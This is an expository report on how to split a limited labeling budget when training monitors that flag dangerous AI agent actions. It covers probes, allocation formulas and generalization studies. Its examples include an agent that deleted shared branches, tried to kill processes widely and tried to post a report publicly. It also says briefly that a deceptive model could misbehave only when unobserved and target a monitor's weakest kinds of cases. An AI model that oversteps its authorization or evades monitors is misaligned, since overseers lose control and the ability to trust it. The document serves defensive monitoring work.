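# Where to spend a limited labeling budget when training AI monitors that must generalize

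## What a monitor's labels buy, and why the choice is hard

A monitor is a classifier that flags dangerous inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. Some monitors check the text sent to a chatbot for requests such as help with a cyberattack. Others check for potentially damaging actions by AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and operating other software. When a monitor flags something, the developer can block it, pass it to a slower and more careful monitor, or send it to a person.

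Developers train and test monitors on labeled examples. A label is a verdict on an example, in the simplest case "dangerous" or "harmless". Each label takes money or an expert's time, and the labeling budget is the total a developer can spend on labels for both training and testing. No budget covers everything an AI system might do, and developers have to spend most of theirs before seeing the cases the monitor will classify in use.

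A monitor usually gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold the developer picks. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, so if a test contains 40 dangerous cases and the monitor flags 30 of them, recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, so 20 flags among 1,000 harmless cases make a rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. At 0.9, the dangerous case gets the higher score in nine pairs out of ten; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

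### Three forms of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of the model it watches, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. It takes the least compute of any form of monitor, because the model produces these activations anyway. It also needs only tens to hundreds of labels, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). But the developer needs access to the model's internals.

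A fine-tuned classifier is a whole language model that a developer has trained further on labeled examples to give verdicts. This takes far more data. The benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) lists training sets of 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma, 13,997 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard, 86,759 for WildGuard from the research institute Ai2, and 1.19 million and 2.80 million for two Alibaba models, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. These products cover many sorts of harm, so a narrow monitor may need less. More data may not help equally on every task. The larger versions of the two Alibaba models start from the same base model, and YuFeng-XGuard, with more than twice the data, scored about 8 F1 points higher at judging a model's written reasoning, but the two were level on users' prompts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. The two models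 differ in more than data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A prompted language model needs no training labels for the task. It judges each case by reasoning from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model of this form to developers who lack the examples to train a classifier for each risk. The company's technical report on the same model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that running it on everything on a platform is slow and expensive. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all three forms and found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation.

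Even a prompted monitor needs labels for testing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against written rules and what the user asked for. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. A fast first pass blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real overstepping ones. Adding a second, more careful check of whatever the first pass flagged cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

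### Where labels come from

Domain experts give the most trustworthy labels, at the highest price. Someone who runs servers can tell a routine command from a destructive one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) relied on cybersecurity experts to label attack requests for Google's misuse probes. Trained generalists cost less. They have studied written guidelines but have no particular background in the field, so they will miss things that take background to see.

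One experiment suggests that the approvals ordinary users give their agents all day are unreliable as labels of harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers, each shown one clearly dangerous command among the routine approval prompts of a coding session, refused it 13.6% of the time. The automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were busy with a coding task and nobody had asked them to label anything, so the 13.6% figure doesn't show how well a careful labeler would perform.

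Language models can label too. For the *TRACE* benchmark, three models voted on each item and had to quote the passage that justified their verdict. If no model in the majority produced a quotation that matched the text, human experts relabeled the item. Cheap labels that are often wrong, whether from non-experts or smaller models, are called weak labels.

With a synthetic example, the label comes before the conversation. The developer asks a language model for, say, 300 conversations in which the assistant's reply could injure someone and 300 in which it could not, so each conversation is already labeled when the model writes it. According to Checkervarty, the training data for probes is almost always synthetic, because labeled conversations are scarcest for the things developers most want to monitor.

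Real incidents are the remaining source, and the closest to what the monitor is for. Anthropic had 52.

### Why the worst cases are the rarest

Anthropic says it has few real cases because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice, capture and label it. With only 52 cases, one more miss raises the measured miss rate by almost two percentage points. The monitor missed 17% of these real cases but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The difference may not come only from using synthetic data, since the real cases were of many kinds, but a developer who had tested only on the synthetic set would have judged the monitor much more favorably.

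Examples of deliberate misbehavior by a model may be even scarcer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons. Developers may have successfully trained the behavior away, or the model may be deceptive and misbehave only rarely, or only when it expects to escape notice. In the second case, developers lack examples of the very behavior the monitor needs to catch.

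Harmless examples, by contrast, are plentiful, and adding them helps somewhat. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognize spam email and dishonest answers, as stand-ins for real misalignment, using one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers). Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of using equal numbers of each, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the best probes. The benefit was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When the spam probes moved from email to text messages, the extra negatives slightly reduced recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones would have. Multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they learned to detect the style of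 the model that wrote the text.

### A $60,000 example

Suppose a company has $60,000 to train a monitor that flags transcripts in which an AI agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. A transcript here is the record of the user's requests and the agent's actions. The company and all its figures are invented. Its agent produces six kinds of transcript: code changes, infrastructure, data analysis, email and calendar, web browsing, and payments.

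Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents show the kind of action the monitor should catch. Claude Code misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a shared server. In an infrastructure session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software. When it failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public site. In other kinds of work, an agent might forward a private thread while arranging a meeting, accept a contract while looking up a price on a website, or pay an invoice that the user wanted it only to check.

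An expert label costs the company $100 and a trained generalist's label $10. It has divided the money into three pots.

| Pot | Amount | Expert labels it would buy | Generalist labels it would buy | Expert labels per kind, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $30,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Testing | $20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | about 33 |
| After launch | $10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 17 |

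Three hundred expert labels are enough to train a probe. Even 3,000 generalist labels are far fewer than the smallest training set in the *TRACE* list, so fine-tuning a classifier looks infeasible unless synthetic examples make up the difference. Using a prompted model would free most of the training budget for testing. The numbers also depend on prevalence, the share of all inputs that are dangerous. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a harmful action, labeling 3,000 random transcripts will find about three that do.

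A kind is a recognizable type of input, such as payments. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the monitor receives in use, which might be 70% code changes and 1% payments. The company does not know that mix when it buys its labels. Distribution shift is a difference between a monitor's training data and the data it receives in use, as when the company trains the monitor on code changes and customers then start using the agent to pay bills.

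### A good score that does not carry over

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of such a shift on probes trained to recognize malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 labeled examples in total. In the usual test, on held-out examples from the same datasets, a probe on one model reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUROC fell to 0.912 on average. The drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 99.5% to 79.4% on another, but barely moved on a third.

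One explanation is that a monitor can score well by recognizing where an example came from. Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so any feature that reveals the source, such as the layout of an email, also reveals the label. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But switching off the source-revealing features Fomin had identified hardly changed the results, and Fomin does not claim they are the cause. Whatever the explanation, the monitor was still weak on some unseen sources after training on a hundred thousand labels from other sources.

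The same problem is larger for agent monitors, since many off-the-shelf guard models were trained on short chats. In *BraveGuard* (2026), such models caught between 20% and 29% of unsafe sessions in which an agent operated a computer, while models trained on that kind of session caught 82% to 92%. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports recall below 10% for ShieldGemma on agent transcripts, whereas in *TRACE* the same model flagged far too much harmless text. The two papers may have set the model up differently, but a developer who knew it from chat data would have expected false alarms rather than missed detections.

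Some monitors generalize well. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on others. Probes for high-stakes situations kept an AUROC of 0.98, while probes for replies that could harm a person scored 0.86 and probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction scored 0.80. The company's target, a harmful action nobody asked for, combines the two lower-scoring concepts, harm and departure from instructions, so the company cannot assume that labels on code changes will help much in monitoring payments.

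### What the company has to decide

The company must decide how many kinds to label for training (the breadth) and how many labels to give each kind (the depth). With 300 expert labels, it could give 50 to each of the six kinds, or 150 each to infrastructure and payments and none to the other four.

A separate choice is how difficult the labeled cases should be. Within payments, the labels can go to blatant cases, such as an agent emptying an account, or to borderline ones, such as a payment similar to one the user approved last week. Anthropic found that most of the misses it examined were borderline. Its monitor had recognized the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said authorized the action.

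Borderline cases also affect who should do the labeling. Ten generalist labels cost as much as one expert label. Whether they are worth as much depends on how often generalists get borderline cases wrong, and the company can learn that only by paying experts to check a sample. The company must also choose which transcripts to label. It can draw at random from its pool of unlabeled transcripts, search the pool for transcripts likely to show trouble, or use active learning, in which the partly trained monitor picks the examples that people label next.

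The remaining decision is how much of the budget to hold back from training. If half of the 200 expert test labels fall on dangerous transcripts, each kind of dangerous transcript gets about 17 labels, and a single miss changes the measured recall for that kind by six percentage points. Shifting money from training to testing would make those recall estimates more precise but the monitor weaker. The $10,000 kept for after launch buys the fewest labels, but it is the only money that can go to a kind of transcript that nobody at the company had thought of before launch.

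## Stating the goal: average performance or the worst case

The number of the company's 300 expert labels that should go to payments depends on what the company means by a good monitor. It could reasonably want either the fewest mistakes across everything its customers do with the agent, or a monitor that performs well on every kind of task, even those customers rarely request.

### The allocation problem

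Suppose there are K kinds. The developer buys n_k labels of kind k at a price of c_k each, and the sum of c_k n_k over all kinds cannot exceed the budget B. Kind k makes up an unknown share w_k of the deployment distribution, and the shares add up to 1.

The calculation also needs an assumption about how error depends on the number of labels. In the simplest model, the monitor's error on kind k is a_k/n_k, where n_k is the number of labels for that kind and a_k is larger for kinds that are harder to learn. If a_k is 20, 200 labels leave an error of 10% and 400 leave 5%. The error can be any rate the developer cares about, such as the share of dangerous transcripts missed at a fixed false positive rate.

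Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition*, derive the same 1/n decline for well-behaved statistical classifiers, but it applies only to the excess over the lowest error that any classifier could reach. So a_k/n_k is best read as the part of the error that more labels can remove.

### When the developer knows the mix

The average error is the sum of w_k a_k/n_k over all kinds. One more label of kind k lowers it by about w_k a_k/n_k², and a dollar buys 1/c_k labels, so the gain per dollar is

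w_k a_k / (c_k n_k²).

If this gain were higher for payments than for code changes, the developer could lower the average error by moving a dollar from code to payments. At the best allocation it is therefore the same for every kind, which means that n_k is proportional to √(w_k a_k / c_k). Scaling the numbers so that they use up the budget gives

n_k = B √(w_k a_k / c_k) / Σ_j √(w_j a_j c_j),

and the average error comes to (Σ_j √(w_j a_j c_j))² / B.

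The square root shifts many labels from common kinds of traffic to rare ones. Suppose 70% of the company's traffic is code changes, 1% is payments, and the other four kinds make up 7.25% each, and all six are equally hard and equally expensive to label. Allocating the 300 labels in proportion to traffic would put 210 on code and 3 on payments. The rule above puts about 125 on code, 15 on payments and 40 on each of the others. Even a rare kind should get some labels because the first few reduce error so much.

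Survey statisticians have long used a similar rule. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual page for a survey-sampling program, gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost of one observation. Price enters this formula exactly as it does above, but group size enters without the square root, because a survey planner minimizes the variance of an estimate, and that variance depends on the square of each group's share of the population.

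Sometimes a developer cannot choose which kinds of transcript to label, because each source supplies a mixture. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) solves this problem for a planner who knows the target mix and the mix at each source. In its example, the planner has $1,000 to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic charges $2 per measurement, and 25% of its patients are active, as in the state. An urban clinic charges $1, but 80% of its patients are active.

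The best plan takes 424 rural and 152 urban measurements, then reweights each group to its true share. The more obvious plan spends everything at the rural clinic, whose 500 patients match the state. Harding and colleagues score plans by effective sample size, the number of perfectly matched observations that would be equally informative. By their formula, the effective sample size is about 529 for the best plan, 500 for the matching plan and only about 346 for 1,000 urban measurements. So copying the deployment distribution is not optimal even when the developer knows it, though it comes close here.

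The method still works with small errors in the assumed mix. Harding and colleagues show that if every share is off by at most 5% of its value, the result is at most about 30% worse than with the true shares. This bound is of little use to a company that doesn't know whether payments will be 1% or 10% of its traffic.

### When any mix may occur

For any mix of traffic, the average error is a weighted average of the errors on the separate kinds, so it never exceeds the error on the worst kind. It equals that error when all the traffic is of that kind. A developer who wants protection against every possible mix therefore has to minimize the largest a_k/n_k.

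If one kind had a larger error than the others, moving money to it would lower the maximum. So the best allocation makes all the errors equal. Call the common error t. Then n_k = a_k/t, the total cost is Σ_j c_j a_j / t, and setting that equal to B gives

t = Σ_j c_j a_j / B and n_k = B a_k / Σ_j c_j a_j.

The number of labels for each kind is proportional to a_k alone and doesn't depend on the kind's share of traffic. Prices affect only how many labels the developer can afford in total, so an expensive kind gets as many labels as an equally difficult cheap one.

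The two rules agree only when each kind's share of deployment is proportional to a_k c_k. A developer who follows the worst-case rule is in effect assuming that deployment is dominated by whatever is hardest and most expensive to label. Calculating that mix lets the developer judge whether the assumption is plausible.

### Two kinds at different prices

A separate example has only two kinds, equally common and equally hard. A label costs $100 for one kind and $10 for the other. The budget is $30,000, and a_k is 20 for both.

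| Plan | Labels at $100 | Labels at $10 | Error, expensive kind | Error, cheap kind | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 228 | 721 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Worst-case rule | 273 | 273 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Same money for each kind | 150 | 1,500 | 13.3% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| In between | 250 | 500 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Choosing the worst-case rule lowers the worst error by about 1.4 percentage points and raises the average error by about 1.6. The developer trades 448 cheap labels for 45 expensive ones. The two rules would lead to the same purchase if 91% of traffic were expensive to label. The worst-case purchase gives fewer errors overall than the average-rule purchase once that kind of traffic exceeds about 76% of the total.

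Splitting the budget evenly is a poor plan because its average error is no better than the worst-case rule's and its worst error is nearly twice as high.

The in-between plan is more attractive. Its average error is 0.2 points higher than the average rule's, but it recovers more than half of the difference in worst error. Compromises tend to sacrifice little because error changes little near the best allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, proves a similar result for surveys, showing that there is a flat region around the best compromise between sampling in proportion to group size and the variance-minimizing rule. A developer torn between the two goals can probably stop well short of either extreme without losing much.

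### What the simple model leaves out

The best allocation depends somewhat on how quickly error falls as labels are added. If error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, as it is in some of the theory below, the average rule would make n_k proportional to (w_k a_k / c_k) to the power 2/3. In the two-kind example, the developer would then buy 4.6 cheap labels for each expensive one instead of 3.2.

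A much bigger omission is that labels of one kind can help with another. Suppose each $10 label helps with the expensive kind a fifth as much as a $100 label does. Per dollar, cheap labels then help with the expensive kind twice as much as expensive ones, so the developer should buy 3,000 cheap labels and no expensive ones. In the model, this lowers the expensive kind's error to 3.3%, less than half the error under either rule.

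That is too optimistic, since a monitor trained entirely on one kind will usually make errors on another that more labels of the first kind won't fix. Still, whether a cheap label improves the monitor by more or less than a tenth as much as an expensive one matters more here than the choice between average and worst case. Developers have to measure this transfer, which the next section discusses.

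### Learning many kinds together

Multi-distribution learning theory gives bounds on how many labels a learner needs to do well on the worst of several kinds of data when it must use the same set of classifiers for all of them. The bounds depend on the number of kinds K, the permitted excess error ε, and the complexity d of the set of classifiers. The usual measure of complexity is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For a linear probe, this is about the number of activations the probe reads.

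Learning each kind separately takes a number of labels that grows with d times K. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) proves that a learner who can choose what to sample next needs a number of labels that grows only with the sum of a term for complexity, d, and a term for the number of kinds, K. The method is a game between two players. One adjusts the classifier to reduce errors on the current mixture of kinds, and the other shifts the mixture toward kinds on which the classifier is doing badly. The next example to label is drawn from the new mixture.

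The second player needs a label from every kind to know where the classifier is doing badly, which would take K new labels at each step. But those K labels remain useful for the next K steps, so the method needs only about two new labels per step on average, regardless of K. For a finite set H of classifiers and a failure probability δ, the total is on the order of (log|H| + K log(K/δ))/ε² labels, and Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao prove a matching lower bound. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to infinite sets of classifiers, with a total of about (d + K)/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

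The saving is easiest to explain when some classifier in the set is right about every kind. Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced a procedure for this case in 2017. The learner trains on an even mixture of all the kinds. If the average error over the kinds is at most ε, at most half of them can have an error of 2ε or above. A small test on each kind shows which ones have low enough error, and the learner trains again on a mixture of the rest. After about log K rounds, no kinds are left. Each round needs enough labels to train one classifier, plus a few per kind for the test.

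Buying labels in several rounds can greatly reduce the number needed. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows this with a case in which most kinds are easy, some are harder and one is very hard, and the learner cannot tell them apart in advance. Suppose there are 100 kinds, of which 89 need 10 labels each, 10 need 100 each and one needs 1,000. A developer who has to order everything at once must buy 1,000 labels of every kind, or 100,000 in all. With three rounds, the developer can buy 10 of each kind, then 100 of each of the 11 kinds still unlearned, then 1,000 of the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, the total is about 11,000.

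In this case, labels of one kind carry no information about the others, so the whole saving comes from finding out which kinds are hard. That suggests the company should not spend its $30,000 in a single order, even if it expects no transfer between kinds.

#### What the theorems assume

The learner must be able to get fresh, randomly drawn labeled examples of any kind on demand, which is hard for rare harmful actions. The theorems bound the number of labels without accounting for differences in price. Their guarantees cover any mixture of the K kinds, but not kinds outside the list. In the general case, the classifier that meets the bound must also be randomized, meaning that it picks one of several trained classifiers at random for each decision. Zhang and colleagues show that a deterministic classifier can require far more labels.

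The bounds also don't predict how many labels a real monitor needs. For a probe that reads 4,000 activations, d/ε at an error of 5% is 80,000 labels, whereas Checkervarty reports that probes need tens to hundreds. The bounds hold even for the worst possible data, and real activations are evidently much easier to learn from.

Wrong labels weaken the result further. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) study labels that are wrong at random up to some fixed rate below one half. For one kind, such noise has little effect on the rate of learning. With many kinds, the learner must also check that a shared classifier is good enough on each. Telling a 25% error rate from a 30% one takes on the order of 1/0.05², or 400, labels per kind. For the company's six kinds that is 2,400 labels, eight times the number of expert labels it has. When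 the classifiers are simple enough (d below about 1/ε), Hanashiro and colleagues prove that sharing is no better than learning every kind separately.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when unlabeled examples are free. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) obtain a total that grows as (d + K) log(1/ε), provided a nearly perfect classifier exists and the plausible classifiers disagree on few examples. At an ε of 1%, the logarithm is 4.6, while 1/ε is 100. If even the best classifier has an error of ν on its worst kind, the total includes an extra term of about Kν/ε². With six kinds, a ν of 5% and an ε of 1%, that term is about 3,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

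### Estimating the allocation from data

Both rules need values of a_k, which are unknown at the start. The natural remedy is to buy a few labels as a pilot, use them to estimate what further labels would be worth, and then spend the rest of the budget. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan do this for individual examples. They use the pilot to estimate how much information a further label would give the classifier, and how far that information would move the boundary between classes in a way that changes decisions. The developer then labels the examples with the highest value per unit of cost. This applies the average rule's equal-gain-per-dollar condition to single examples instead of kinds. They prove that in large samples, a pilot that takes up a vanishing share of the sample is enough to match the best possible plan.

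Labels can differ in value even when the classifier is equally uncertain about them. In one of the paper's examples, the true boundary is a straight line, and all points at the same distance from it are equally uncertain. Yet a label three units along the line from the center is ten times as valuable as one at the center, because it does more to fix the line's angle. The method's advantage was modest in a test on satellite images with six types of land cover. Its average error was lower than that of a design that targets overall statistical information, but it did not consistently beat simple uncertainty-based selection, and the differences became small as the budget grew. The method also treats the pilot's population as the target, so it estimates difficulty but not the unknown mix of cases.

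Zang, Turkcan and colleagues study how to choose between whole sources. They divide the budget into rounds, and in each round an algorithm picks one source to sample and annotate, balancing sources that look worthwhile against ones it has rarely tried. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

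Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, estimate overlap instead. They fine-tune a separate language model on each of 309 tasks and measure how well it predicts the answers in the other tasks. A task gets more weight in the training mixture if it resembles many others, but tasks that closely resemble each other split the weight between them. They report that the resulting mixture beat simple rules, such as equal shares, across three model families.

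These mixtures were for teaching language models skills, and the labeled data already existed. A company with no labels yet would have to pay for a usable classifier on each kind before it could measure the overlap. The answer also depends on a correction that spreads the weight out, without which the optimum put everything on a single task. For six kinds, a small pilot and a table of how well each kind's monitor does on the others would probably provide most of the same information.

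### Which goal to choose

The best argument for the worst-case goal is that the mix of cases may change in response to the monitor. Attackers try different approaches and keep the one that works. A deceptive model of the sort Tyagi and Heimersheim describe, which misbehaves only when it expects to escape notice, would concentrate on whichever kind of case the monitor handles worst. Traffic shares measured before launch then don't predict where the dangerous cases will be, so the relevant measure is the error on the worst kind.

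Protecting the worst group need not lower average accuracy much. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao compared ordinary training with a version of their method on existing datasets. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group rose from 41% to 89% while average accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. The trade-off was worse on a language task, where accuracy rose 4 points on the worst group but fell almost 8 on average. When they stopped training early on the same task, their method reached 43% on the worst group, compared with 66% for ordinary training. The experiments changed how often training used each group's existing examples and added no new labels, so they are evidence about the trade-off between the goals but not about the saving in labels.

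The worst-case goal can waste money on kinds of cases that hardly ever occur or that nobody can learn, and the second problem is more serious. Suppose 10% of the expensive cases in the two-kind example are impossible to classify correctly, however many labels the developer buys. The average rule still gives the same allocation, since no label can reduce that 10%, and the errors are 18.8% on the expensive kind and 2.8% on the cheap kind. Under the worst-case rule, the developer now buys 288 expensive labels and only 118 cheap ones, and both errors are 16.9%. This lowers the error on the expensive kind by less than 2 points while raising it on the cheap kind by 14. The standard guarantee in multi-distribution learning has the same defect, because it only ensures that no kind's error is much worse than the best achievable worst case, so one unlearnable kind weakens the guarantee for all of them.

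A developer can avoid this by comparing the error on each kind with the lowest error attainable on that kind. In the example, the developer would then go back to buying 273 labels for each kind. But this requires finding out the lowest attainable error, and Hanashiro and colleagues prove that with noisy labels this stricter goal requires additional labels, at least on the order of K√d/ε. A rougher safeguard is to cap the number of labels for any one kind and to stop buying when a new batch no longer improves the monitor.

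Average error counts all mistakes alike, even though an unauthorized payment may do far more damage than a clumsy calendar invitation. Multiplying each w_k by h_k, the harm from one mistake of that kind, corrects this and makes n_k proportional to √(w_k h_k a_k / c_k). In the earlier example with 1% payments, if a mistake about a payment did 25 times the usual harm, the number of payment labels would rise from 15 to 62 and the number of code labels would fall from 125 to 104. The worst-case version equalizes h_k a_k/n_k, so labels rise in direct proportion to harm, and a rough guess about harm affects the allocation much more. If the concern is missed harms, w_k should also be the kind's share of dangerous transcripts, not of all transcripts, and the company knows even less about that share.

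A developer who can bound the mix without knowing it can take a middle course and plan for the worst mix within those bounds. If the expensive kind in the two-kind example will make up between 30% and 60% of traffic, the worst mix is 60%, and the developer would order about 238 expensive and 616 cheap labels, close to what the average rule gives. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the problem up with performance targets, a time horizon and a penalty for missing a target. That suits a company whose budget can still change, because it shows what a stricter target would cost.

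The company's monitor is mainly for accidents, such as an agent misreading an instruction, and accidents aren't aimed at the monitor's weak points. That favors the harm-weighted average, computed for the least favorable mix the company considers plausible. If the company later wants the same monitor to catch an agent trying to avoid detection, it will have to move toward equal errors and accept more mistakes on ordinary traffic.

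## Choosing which kinds to cover, and how deeply

Both allocation rules start from a list of kinds and treat a label as useless outside its own kind. A company with no traffic yet has to write that list from what it knows about its product. It can then measure how much labels on one kind help with another, and can do much of this before paying for expert labels.

### Writing the list

Checkervarty wrote such lists for three concepts a monitor might detect: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that do what the user asked. Each entry describes a situation, the format of the conversation, and what separates a positive example from a negative one. In one entry for high-stakes situations, a user sends a surgical note in a single long message. The example is positive if the note describes a catheter procedure on a malformed heart and negative if it describes a routine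 endoscopy. In another, an agent calls a tool, and the example is positive if the call issues a tornado warning and negative if it looks up last year's energy use.

These entries are settings, while the six for instruction-following cover five ways of failing: refusing a harmless request, answering from a stereotype, contradicting a document the user supplied, exaggerating a text, and answering an earlier question instead of the latest one. The last has two entries, one for conversations with supplied documents and one for ordinary dialogue.

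The company's six kinds of transcript are settings too. Anthropic's incidents suggest three failures to pair with them: the agent misreads an instruction, does more than the user authorized, or works around an obstacle it should have reported. Pairing every setting with every failure gives 18 kinds, with about 17 of the 300 expert labels for each. A simpler plan is to keep the six kinds and spread each kind's labels across all three failures.

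Varying the training data may achieve little if it varies in the wrong respect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model either to be honest or to deceive, gave it the same factual statements in both cases, and trained each probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had been given. The wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC between probes, while the subject and form of the statements explained 2.5%. A developer who had gathered statements from a dozen fields would have gained almost nothing from that variety.

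The length of an input can matter as much as its subject. When Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts, it missed 88% of the cyberattack requests in very long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe missed only 3% without any long training examples, so a developer can sometimes change the monitor instead of buying labels for another kind of input.

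Checkervarty also measured how much a list of kinds helps. Four language models wrote synthetic training conversations, either from a definition of the concept alone or from the definition plus the list. With 590 examples, the list raised average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction-following and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes situations. For harmful replies, AUROC stayed at 0.89. Checkervarty knew the test sets and wrote one entry for each, so a list written without that knowledge would probably help less.

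Entries need some detail about format. Checkervarty also tried very short prompts, each with one sentence describing a single kind and one sentence for each label. On eight of the 14 test sets, probes trained on the resulting data came within 0.03 AUROC of probes trained with the full list. On four others they fell clearly short, in one case by 0.23, because the short prompt left out a feature of the format that the label depended on.

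Every kind also needs both dangerous and harmless examples, so that a monitor can't score well just by recognizing the source. Checkervarty built the instruction-following tests from pairs that share the user's message and differ only in the final reply, so the topic can't reveal the label. For the company, a transcript with an unauthorized payment should have a counterpart in which the user makes a similar request and the agent makes only authorized payments.

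### The case for more kinds

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether training on more kinds of data helps probes generalize. The probes read the activations of a small Llama 2 model and classified answers as correct or incorrect. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular dataset, was right on 82% of held-out cases from that dataset but on only 54% of cases from eight others, where guessing would score 50%. Training on 41 datasets from 14 types of task raised accuracy on the same eight to about 70%, although the training data included none of those datasets or their task types.

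Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so roughly 400 examples in total worked about as well as more than 30,000. Adding more types of task, however, generally kept raising accuracy.

But 70% is poor for a monitor, and training on 41 other datasets did not make up for leaving out the eight test datasets. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from those eight, the accuracy of one type of probe rose from 69% to 79%. On one set of news summaries, it rose from 64% to 90%.

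Two studies of language-model training are also relevant to breadth, but only by analogy, because neither trained a monitor. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget among tasks. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on part of a pool of 90,000 examples and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge and reasoning.

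| Plan | 20,000 labels | 30,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 45.7% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Equal numbers per task | 45.8% | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| More for tasks with low model confidence | 47.9% | 48.3% | 48.5% |

Labeling the whole pool gave 48.9%. Equal allocation was no better than random selection at the two smaller budgets. A better plan gave each task at least five examples, then divided the rest in inverse proportion to the model's average confidence in its answers on that task. On a second, smaller pool, equal allocation was again no improvement, while the confidence-based plan beat training on the whole pool by about 4 points.

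So this work supports setting a minimum number of labels for every kind more than it supports dividing labels equally. The company could copy the method by having a prompted model judge unlabeled transcripts of each kind, then buying more labels for the kinds where the model is least certain. The model's uncertainty gives a rough estimate of the difficulty a_k in the allocation rules without requiring any labels. The estimate will be misleading if the model is confidently wrong about a kind, which is quite possible for the unusual ones.

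Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for breadth in *DIVE*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use software tools. In one series of training sets, they kept the number of examples at 12,000 and expanded the tools from one subject area to four. In another, they used only web search and browsing tools and increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the model trained on the broad set of 12,000 examples outperformed the one trained on the narrow set of 48,000.

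They also compared two ways of adding variety. Starting from finance tools, they either kept creating new combinations of the same tools or added tools from other fields. New combinations improved the results for a while and then stopped helping, whereas new tools kept improving them. For a monitor, a new combination might correspond to another code change in a different programming language, and a new tool to the first transcript involving a payment.

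### Variety or closeness to the target

The broad training set in Chen and colleagues' experiment covered finance and medicine, and three of the nine unfamiliar benchmarks were in those fields, so variety may have helped partly by bringing the training data closer to the tests.

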